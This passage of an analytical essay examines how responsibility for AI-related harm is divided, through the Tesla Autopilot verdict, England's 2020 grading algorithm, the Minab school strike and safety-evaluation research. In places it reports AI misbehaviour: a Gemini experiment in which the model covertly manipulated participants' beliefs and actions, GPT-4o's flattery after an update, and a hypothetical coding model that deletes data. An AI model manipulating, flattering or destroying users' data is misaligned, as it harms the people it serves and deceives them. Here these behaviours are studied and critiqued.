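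These degrees are not shares, because they add up to 2 for the database and 1 for the payments. They also have an odd consequence for disputes between developers and deployers. If the agency had made another mistake that was enough on its own to stop the payments, the model's degree would fall to 1/3, although the model would be no better. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

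The degree of responsibility also depends on how the analyst describes the case. In one of their examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. The degree for the child who threw that rock is 1/2 or 1, depending on how the analyst represents the throws and which alternatives count as reasonable. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, writes that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. This match makes the measure a plausible description of ordinary judgment, but doesn't show that ordinary judgment measures anything in the events themselves.

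Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they believed before acting. Suppose a developer knows that its model tends to delete things and believes that 60 percent of its customers have loose permissions. If both factors are needed for harm, the developer's degree of blame for a deletion at a given customer is 0.6. A customer that knew its permissions were loose but saw only a 5 percent chance that the model was flawed has a degree of 0.05. If the customer ought to have read a published warning, a lawyer could argue for using the much higher figure that would follow from having read it.

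### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts have to divide the harm even when its causes interact, since someone has to bear the loss. One solution is joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover everything from any one wrongdoer. Chockler and Halpern explain that if two children break a $100 bottle and one has no money, the owner can collect the full $100 from the other. In other cases the jury assigns percentages of fault and each defendant's payment depends on its percentage.

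A Florida case over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, shows how such percentages work. On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

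Angulo and Benavides Leon's family argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads for which it was unsuitable, it didn't make drivers pay enough attention, and its automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the only cause. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, and the car had given him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. McGee admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention.

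That admission shows that McGee's distraction was a but-for cause, but it doesn't rule out Autopilot as another one. Tesla's better argument was that none of the missing features would have changed the result. It said it had tested the top-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and found that none could have avoided the collision. This is good evidence about the braking available at the time, but weaker evidence about whether McGee would have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable there, which nobody can test. Tesla called the opposing experts' answers speculation, but its own answer also depends on how McGee would have behaved.

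Before the trial began, the judge had largely rejected the argument that only the driver, McGee, was to blame, according to Marquette University Law School. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, who had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reports that the jury considered Tesla significantly responsible because its technology had failed, even though McGee was distracted.

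The jury's 33 percent is a judgment about fault, so it reflects how badly each party behaved as well as what each caused. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld identifies several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another, and considers whether courts could use such comparisons to apportion responsibility. The jury's figure also doesn't separate the model from its deployment, because it covers all the alleged defects together. At least two of them, the lack of limits on where Autopilot worked and the weak monitoring of drivers, concern the system around the model.

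The damages came to $329 million, CBT News reports, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Tesla bore 33 percent of the fault, so it owed that share of the other $129 million, or about $43 million, plus all of the punitive damages. Its total was about $243 million, or 74 percent of the damages. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million.

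Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding one safety technology without others and will discourage new ones. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

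That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million and make the jury's percentage matter even more, because each percentage point of fault would be worth about $1.3 million in compensation and $3.9 million in punitive damages. No evidence about the crash could justify a change from 33 to 34 percent, but that change would cost Tesla over $5 million.

### Measuring effects and choosing repairs

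Researchers can measure the four rates in the coding example without dividing them into shares. They would run the flawed and sound models on the same tasks, first with loose permissions and then with tight ones. Comparing the models within each setting gives the effect of the model, and comparing the settings for each model gives the effect of permissions. Anthropic did half of such an experiment when it compared Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox. The other half would test both models in a sound sandbox.

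Low incident rates are hard to measure. In 10,000 tasks with tight permissions, the flawed model would have 2 incidents on average and the sound model 1. If incidents occur independently, the sound model would have at least as many incidents as the flawed one in about 39 percent of such experiments. Researchers would need far more tasks to detect this difference, though 10,000 are plenty to distinguish 40 incidents from 4. Tests may also miss changes in people's behavior, such as a company loosening permissions because it trusts its new model.

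The best repair also depends on how much it costs and how many deployments it covers. Suppose 1,000 companies each use the flawed model for 10,000 tasks a year. Repairing the model costs the developer $5 million, and tightening permissions costs each company $20,000. The table compares the two repairs over one year.

| Companies with loose permissions | Repair | Incidents prevented | Total cost | Cost per incident prevented |
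|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Model | 36,000 | $5 million | $139 |
| All 1,000 | Permissions | 38,000 | $20 million | $526 |
| 200 | Model | 8,000 | $5 million | $625 |
| 200 | Permissions | 7,600 | $4 million | $526 |

Whether all 1,000 companies have loose permissions or only 200 do, the better repair is the one with the smaller effect, because it costs less per incident prevented. If all of them do, permissions have the larger effect and the larger Shapley share, but repairing the model costs about a quarter as much per incident prevented. If only 200 do, repairing the model prevents more incidents in total, because it also helps slightly at the other 800, but tightening permissions costs less per incident prevented.

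Whichever repair comes first makes the other less valuable. Once the developer has repaired the model, a company that tightens its permissions prevents only 3 more incidents a year, at $6,667 each. That is worth spending if a typical incident means losing customers' records, but not if it means restoring a test database from a backup.

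## Blaming the algorithm and blaming the user

Governments and companies usually have to explain an incident in public before anyone has estimated what each repair would cost or how many incidents it would prevent. They have a reason to prefer explanations that blame something other than their own decisions, and their critics may prefer whichever explanation is most alarming. A motive for shifting blame doesn't prove that anyone has shifted it, because a self-serving explanation can still be correct.

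### Three ways to misplace blame

Scapegoating the algorithm means blaming software for harm that resulted mainly from people's decisions. Outsiders can do it as easily as the organization responsible.

Agency laundering begins earlier, when an organization hands a decision to a technology. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe it in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) as obscuring one's moral responsibility by having a technology or process take an action, and letting that keep others from demanding an account of the results. Their examples include software that rates schoolteachers.

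A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea in a 2019 article. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation. Critics see an example in Tempe, where Arizona prosecuted the Uber operator but did not charge the company.

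Agency laundering, scapegoating and moral crumple zones can all occur in one case. Suppose a city wants to halve its spending on housing grants and buys software that rejects enough applications to do so. Officials launder their agency if they tell applicants that an objective system assessed them and that nobody at the city can explain the result. If the mayor later responds to protests by saying that the software malfunctioned, that is scapegoating, and it depends on applicants distrusting software that the officials needed them to trust. If the city then dismisses a clerk who had two minutes to confirm each rejection, the clerk is a moral crumple zone.

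Anyone who calls software a scapegoat or a clerk a crumple zone is accusing others of misplacing blame, and so assumes an answer about what caused the incident. The accusation is wrong if the software malfunctioned, or if the clerk had plenty of time and ignored clear warnings.

### The "mutant algorithm"

The British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, instructed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years as far as possible. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual's formula used the rankings but not the predicted grades. It estimated a distribution of grades from the school's recent results, adjusted it for the current pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned grades in order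 of rank.

If 10 percent of a school's history pupils had received an A in the past, and the current class of 20 had similar earlier attainment, only the top two would get an A, even if their teacher thought five deserved one. Small classes provided too little data for this method, so their pupils' grades were based wholly or partly on the teacher's predictions. This tended to help private schools, where small classes are more common.

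On August 13, pupils received their results for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. About 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results robust and dependable that day. Four days later, after protests, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades instead. On August 26 Johnson told a group of pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

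The formula did what Ofqual designed it to do, although "mutant" suggests an unexpected change. The teachers' predictions would have put about 38 percent of A-level grades at A or above, compared with about 25 percent the year before. Anyone told to keep the distribution steady would have had to lower many of them. The government chose that objective, which was defensible because universities and employers compare pupils from different years. The government also decided to cancel the exams, although Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator had considered socially distanced exams the best option.

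Johnson's remark was therefore scapegoating. It is less clear whether the government had also laundered its agency. Ministers presented the formula's output as dependable, but Ofqual published more than 300 pages on how the formula worked, which does not look like a refusal to account for it.

The technical explanation has some merit too. When Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 data, it gave many pupils a different grade from the one they had earned in the exam. Another design might also have treated large and small classes more equally. But no formula could have determined how a particular pupil would have done in an exam that never took place.

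### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016.

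The US military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and can list and rank possible targets. It has incorporated Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

Many critics at first suspected AI, and Claude in particular. The press had recently reported that US forces used Claude in capturing Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. These were reasons to ask about Claude but not evidence about the strike. On March 7, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike without giving evidence, as ProPublica reported. Four days later, US officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

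*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on March 18, gave a fuller version. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said the base had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Analysts had either missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add that information to the targeting database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Kevin Baker also blamed outdated targeting data in a Guardian essay, *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing. The truth is far more worrying*.

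Stale data explains why planners mistook a school for part of a base, but not why nobody caught the mistake in the following decade, which was the main subject of later reports. In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people planning the strike never saw the note. CNN reported that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

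In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Torpey (2026) summarizes the account in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The officials named three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Users had entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale or contradictory records, although it is unclear why.

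There were also fewer people to catch the mistake. Teams responsible for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent across the Defense Department, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from 10 people to one. None of them reviewed the site before the launch. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger program would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

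The September account makes "humans, not AI" look too simple. At least one human analyst had noticed that the site had changed, and the software gave other people false confidence. Albergotti's article had partly anticipated this by quoting Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Maven project, on the risk of relying too heavily on machine outputs. But the September account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to discuss a contractor's software rather than the commanders who ignored warnings.

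### Palantir's reply and two database entries

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts supported the first claim, saying that the government is mainly responsible for the data that goes into Maven. But a company can meet its contract and still sell a product with a dangerous gap.

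After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. A safer design therefore seems to have been feasible, as the alternative-design standard for a defect requires. It is unknown whether the new features would have caught the error at Minab. Any such defect would be in the software around the model, because no public evidence shows that Claude or another model misread anything about the school.

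Militaries may share responsibility for the lack of features that prevent civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

Public incident records describe Claude's role less carefully. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, a software-written entry, attributes a "fatal targeting error" to a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude". Its explanation, however, concerns Anthropic's contract dispute, finds no report of actual harm, and classifies the event as a hazard instead of an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* names Palantir and Anthropic as alleged developers and describes the system as "reportedly implicated". Software labeled the main cause as "AI", although one of the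 record's two articles is Baker's essay. A count of incidents based on that label would include Minab as a failure of AI.

### What the Pentagon has not published

The Pentagon officially says the incident is under investigation. According to CNN's sources, the independent investigator's findings reached Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded them in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that publication would wait until after the November 3 elections. O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26. It also has not publicly answered the more than 120 House Democrats who asked in March what part Maven and other AI tools played.

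In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The finding concerns a legal duty, so it would stand even if the software had contributed to the mistake.

| Explanation | What the public has | What could test it |
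|---|---|---|
| Claude or another model made an error | Reports that Maven incorporates Claude | Logs of what the model read and produced about the site |
| The targeting data was stale | Satellite images and several consistent reports | The database record and the dates on which analysts reviewed it |
| Users trusted Maven too much | Unnamed officials' accounts | Interviews, training materials and what users saw on screen |
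| Commanders allowed too few checks | Staffing figures and unnamed officials' accounts | Orders, warnings and approvals from before the strike |

Current evidence best supports stale data as the explanation, followed closely by missing checks. Overreliance on Maven is plausible, but the case for it depends on a few people's accounts of a document that nobody outside the government has been able to examine.

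### What followed 962 incidents

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looks for patterns in how people and organizations respond to AI harm. It analyzes 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 related reports. The developer and the deployer were both known in 71.5 percent of the incidents, and they were the same organization in almost 45 percent.

Knowing whom to hold responsible didn't seem to produce more accountability. Editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as official responses, but only five were direct public responses from a developer or deployer. Those five expressed an intention to improve without explaining what the organization had learned or would change. Other tagged reports quoted company statements to journalists or regulators, and these statements often blamed a user or a third party. For example, when Sports Illustrated was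 accused of using AI to create fake authors and their articles, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans had written the articles.

| | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with tagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer are the same | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

The second row looks odd because an unknown developer can't respond, but most incidents in that group involve deepfakes, and the tagged reports describe what victims, schools and lawmakers did. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for instance, parents organized and legislators proposed new laws. The table may show that people demand new rules when they have nobody to sue. It doesn't show that anonymous offenders are more accountable than large companies. Part of the difference may also arise because the editors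 began tagging responses only in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common.

Who was harmed also seemed to matter. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but when one of its systems harmed another organization, it opened an investigation within a month. This compares only two cases, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence for the pattern tentative. Among 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, they noticed that journalists tended to blame Tesla when cars on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, although Elish's work suggests they would blame the driver.

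The study can't show how often companies shift blame unfairly. It relies on news reports, and most of the incidents have no tagged response. A company that blames a user may also be right, and judging whether it is requires evidence about the particular incident.

### Telling deflection from explanation

Investigators can usefully ask who chose the objective that led to the harm. In the grades case, the government chose it and the formula implemented it. In the Iran campaign, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But people choose the objectives of every AI system, so investigators who asked only this question would always attribute the harm to people. The question helps explain an incident only when the harm came from pursuing the objective, not when the software departed from it.

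James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, recommended judging a worker's mistake by asking whether someone else with similar training would have acted differently in the same situation. Investigators can ask the same question about software. A clerk with a calculator and Ofqual's instructions would have lowered the same grades. At Minab, a planner with the same database and no Maven could well have chosen the same site. A similar error occurred in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers misidentified the building and databases still listed the embassy at its old address. But a slower process at Minab might have left more time to check a recent image, so the comparison doesn't rule out that Maven contributed.

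People and organizations could have stopped the harm only if they had the necessary knowledge, authority and time. English ministers had all three. Scotland had used a similar method and abandoned its results on August 11, two days before England published its own. Time was probably a smaller obstacle at Minab than the pace of the strikes suggests. Looking at each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, which is one eight-hour shift for 21 people or about four weeks for Central Command's remaining specialist in civilian harm. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had the knowledge but apparently no authority over the target list. If the Pentagon blamed "the analysts" as a group, that analyst would be a moral crumple zone.

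Repairs offer another check, because an explanation of an incident implies what should change. The government gave up on a steady distribution of grades, which suggests that the objective was the problem. If the grading formula had malfunctioned, the government could have corrected it and run it again. Palantir's new features fit an explanation in which stale data passed through software that didn't check it. The Pentagon stopped using Claude because of the contract dispute, so that decision is not evidence that Claude caused the strike. Repairs can also mislead because organizations often choose the cheapest or least embarrassing one. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's civilian protection center had nine staff in July, down from 40 in January 2025, but the fact that the cuts were left in place doesn't show that they were harmless.

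These questions can also confirm that software was at fault. For example, OpenAI was right to blame its April 2025 update for GPT-4o's flattery, because restoring the earlier version ended the episode.

Companies that cite user error should face the same questions. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed 67 percent of the sepsis patients at their hospital. Richards and colleagues recount that an Epic spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice. But the hospital had set its alerts within the range Epic recommended, so another careful hospital would probably have had similar trouble. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The advice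 supports Epic's point that local conditions matter, but the revision suggests that the original model also needed work.

Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage fares somewhat better, because its new peer review does address misconfigured access.

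## Safety testing at the level of the model, its users and society

A company that blames users for an incident has a stronger case if it tested the product with users beforehand. Many developers mainly test the model, which can lead them into the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues describe. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose testing at three layers, each including more of the surrounding context.

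### The three layers

At the capability layer, testers examine the AI system alone, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on institutions, the economy, the environment and whole populations.

For false information, a capability test would measure how often a model makes false statements. An interaction test would measure how often readers believe them, which may depend on whether the app labels its output as AI-generated. A systemic test might track public trust in the news, which also depends on how well fact-checkers do their work.

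| | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the system produce? | What happens when people use it? | What changes in institutions and populations? |
| Typical methods | Benchmarks, human ratings of outputs, adversarial testing | Behavioral experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations |
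| Who is best placed to run it | The model's developer, with outside auditors as a check | The company that builds the application | Governments and other outside bodies |
| Example of a result | An error rate on a set of questions | A difference between people with and without the system | A change in hospital admissions compared with places that lack the system |

Testers can work on all three layers at once and need not take them in order. A study that involves people does not necessarily test the interaction layer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 paper on harmful uses of AI, points out that people in safety tests typically rate a model's outputs. Those ratings don't show how the model affects the people who give them.

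### From the 2023 survey to recent system cards

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind also collected the safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 10, 2023. Of these, 85.6 percent were capability evaluations, 9.1 percent concerned human interaction and 5.3 percent concerned systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). Three-quarters dealt with text, only four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video. Each published method is counted once, so a large trial counts the same as a short list of test questions.

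Developers have since filled part of the gap in testing how people interact with models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google had already published some of the results in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which reports the model's test results. Participants gave their opinion on a question about policy, finance or health. They then either discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side, or read cards that favored one side. Afterward they gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by committing money.

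The model could change both beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A developer that counts only the manipulative passages in a model's outputs could therefore misjudge the danger to users.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two "uplift trials" among its biological risk tests. These trials compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Other tests of risks to users still assess only the model's output. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it added a test for unhealthy emotional reliance in which language models grade the answers. A good score shows that the answers follow OpenAI's policy, but not that users become less dependent.

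Surveys suggest that progress is uneven. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations still test isolated answers, without the interface or the user. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored, from 0 to 3, how much detail developers and outsiders reported on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison is probably skewed in outsiders' favor, because a developer that reports nothing scores 0, while outsiders are mostly included because they have tested something. The decline in developers' own reporting on bias and environmental impact is better evidence of a problem.

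The reasons are partly organizational. One developer's representative told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The survey left out effects on people and society, so it can't show whether the systemic gap has narrowed.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Medical chatbots have been through many capability tests. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to write 5,000 scenarios for one of these tests, HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A language model scores the answers, and its scores matched doctors' scores about as often as doctors' scores matched each other.

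A capability test can also expose a serious defect. Digital Health Insights reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases. Its advice was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. In one case it recognized signs of early respiratory failure and still told the patient to wait. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports OpenAI's objection that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which people add context over several messages.

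Testing at the interaction layer examines whether conversation with a model helps users. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in Britain, first released as a preprint in 2025 and then published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, their usual resources, such as a search engine. Participants had to identify possible conditions and choose a course of action, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

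Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either task. In the 30 conversations the researchers examined, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Slight changes in a question could produce very different advice. Users also struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones.

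This counts against OpenAI's reply about ChatGPT Health, because performance dropped sharply in back-and-forth conversation. But the trial used older, general-purpose models, and a newer product designed to ask questions might do better. The participants were also only imagining that they were ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. On the other hand, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that patients often start with a vague or minimized concern, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants worked from a doctor's description.

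### When the model passes and the combination fails

The two rows of results support different explanations. People using the models failed to identify a relevant condition in more than 65.5 percent of cases, while the models alone failed in 5.1 percent. Even if every one of the models' failures carried over to users, they would account for less than 8 percent of users' failures, so a test of the models alone would have missed most of this problem. Users failed to identify the right course of action in 55.8 percent of cases, and the models alone failed in 43.7 percent. The models' failures could therefore account for up to 78 percent of users' failures, and a test of the models alone would have revealed much of the problem.

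Some failures that appear only when people use a model are still caused by the model. A model may change its advice when a user rephrases a question, and tests that use one complete, well-written description don't reveal this weakness. A model may also fail to ask about missing symptoms when a doctor would. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* therefore proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Developers can test both without recruiting patients. An interaction trial can thus uncover a model defect that developers then learn to catch at the capability layer.

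Safety tests that never included users don't rule out a model as a cause of an incident, even if the developer can show that the model passed them all. A failure in use doesn't show that the deployer was careless, either. Investigators could test whether the model contributed by running the same app with a model that asks follow-up questions and with one that doesn't, then comparing the results.

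Benchmarks can also exaggerate what a better model would achieve. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o outscored the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 points in one of the setups with users. Benchmarks can understate differences too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that models with similar capability scores can behave differently and affect people differently. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of how much difference another model would have made to users, which complicates the claim that it would have prevented an incident.

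### Measuring effects on a health service

Suppose a national health service wants to offer a medical chatbot to everyone. A systemic test would measure how many emergency patients reach the hospital too late, how many people with minor complaints go to emergency departments, and how long everyone waits for an appointment. It would also compare these effects between rich and poor areas.

The health service could introduce the chatbot in randomly chosen regions first. If late emergencies rose from 40 to 46 per 100,000 people in those regions, and from 40 to 44 elsewhere, the chatbot's estimated effect would be 2 per 100,000, not 6. The other 4 would probably have occurred anyway, perhaps because of a bad flu season.

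Even this design would estimate only the effect of adding one more product, not the effect of medical chatbots in general, because people in the other regions can use ChatGPT or a rival. If the company updated the model halfway through, the estimate would cover a mixture of versions. Without random assignment, the effect is even harder to isolate, because people who turn to a chatbot may be those who can't get a doctor's appointment.

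A pilot can also be too small to show the effects of wide adoption. A trial with 500 patients might find that the chatbot gets people to a doctor sooner, but if millions used it, the extra appointments could make everyone wait longer. Weidinger and colleagues warn that such effects can cancel out what a small experiment finds.

Rare harms are another reason to measure at scale. One in six American adults, or roughly 44 million people, asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* (2026). If one in 100,000 of them delayed urgent care each month because of bad advice, about 440 people a month would be at risk. A trial with 1,298 participants would have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one such case.

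Systemic testing is relatively easy in medicine because hospitals record what happens to patients. Measures of trust or well-being are weaker because researchers must first agree on what to count, and many things besides AI affect both. An estimate of a single product's effect on these outcomes may never be precise enough to settle a dispute about what caused the harm.

### Effects that take months

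Some harms to individual users also build up slowly. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them in ten weekly conversations. The amount of text may be similar, but the weekly pattern may indicate a greater risk, and a test that covers only one conversation can't detect that pattern.

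Mitchell and colleagues find drawbacks in every method. Randomized trials can identify causes, but they usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Records of ordinary conversations are more realistic, but companies hold most of them, and the records alone can't show what caused a change in a user. Testing with simulated users is cheap and harms nobody, but the simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks missing from their training data. *ChatBench* treats simulation as a promising way to reduce costs, but Bean and colleagues' trial is a reason for caution, because simulated patients failed to predict the problems that real people had.

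### Slow trials and fast releases

Developers release new models every few months, so by the time a careful trial is published, few people may still use the model it tested. GPT-4o was 21 months old when *Nature Medicine* published Bean and colleagues' trial. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that this delay is typical. The median randomized trial studied a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Of the 11,628 medical publications on language models that the paper covers, only 2.5 percent used a randomized, controlled or prospective design.

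Bin Tareaf and colleagues mainly blame researchers' choice of models rather than slow trials. They found that 62 percent of randomized trials studied a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of families still under development were no further behind than other kinds of study. But there were only 22 such trials. The comparison also doesn't fully rule out delay as the cause, because a trial that starts with a current model and takes two years may end with a discontinued one.

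Their proposed remedy, designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model, is sensible either way. An old trial also keeps some of its value. GPT-4o's accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the models of late 2026 are, but people probably still leave out symptoms they don't know are important.

Cost is a weaker objection for large developers. Paying 1,300 online participants $20 each would cost $26,000, plus the time of doctors and researchers. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model would find this harder to afford, but it could use fewer participants and test only the most dangerous uses.

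Developers can test more than a model's capabilities before release. At the interaction layer, they could run Bean and colleagues' design on an unreleased model, since it needs only volunteers and fictional patients. At the systemic layer, nobody can observe a product's actual effects on society until people use it, but a limited pilot or a forecast is possible before a general release. Forecasts can be vague, however. For example, knowing that a model can do many of a nurse's tasks doesn't establish whether nurses will become more productive or lose their jobs.

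Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model with people in advance, so Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with plausible high-risk uses and monitoring what happens after release. They also acknowledge that early tests can influence a product's design the most but provide the least information about its effects. For a medical chatbot, a developer could repeat a short user trial before each major update, while the health service continuously tracked emergency cases that arrived late.

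## Preventing recurrence by fixing the model or by managing safety

Testing can reveal a problem, but someone still has to decide how to keep it from causing another incident. A developer can fix the model, changing what the system produces, by retraining it, withdrawing a version or filtering the outputs. A filter is outside the model but has the same purpose. Safety management changes how an organization finds and handles hazards. It includes naming a person responsible for each risk, reviewing hazards before a launch, limiting what software may do, giving someone authority to halt work, learning from incidents and protecting employees who object.

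| | Model fix | Safety management |
|---|---|---|
| How it should prevent incidents | The system stops producing the harmful output | People notice hazards sooner, and a single mistake does less damage |
| Speed | Hours to withdraw a version, weeks or months to retrain | An afternoon to narrow a permission, years to change habits |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model, but usually one fault | One organization, but many faults, including unknown ones |
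| Measure of success | How often the fault appears before and after the fix | Accident rates, compared with those of similar organizations |

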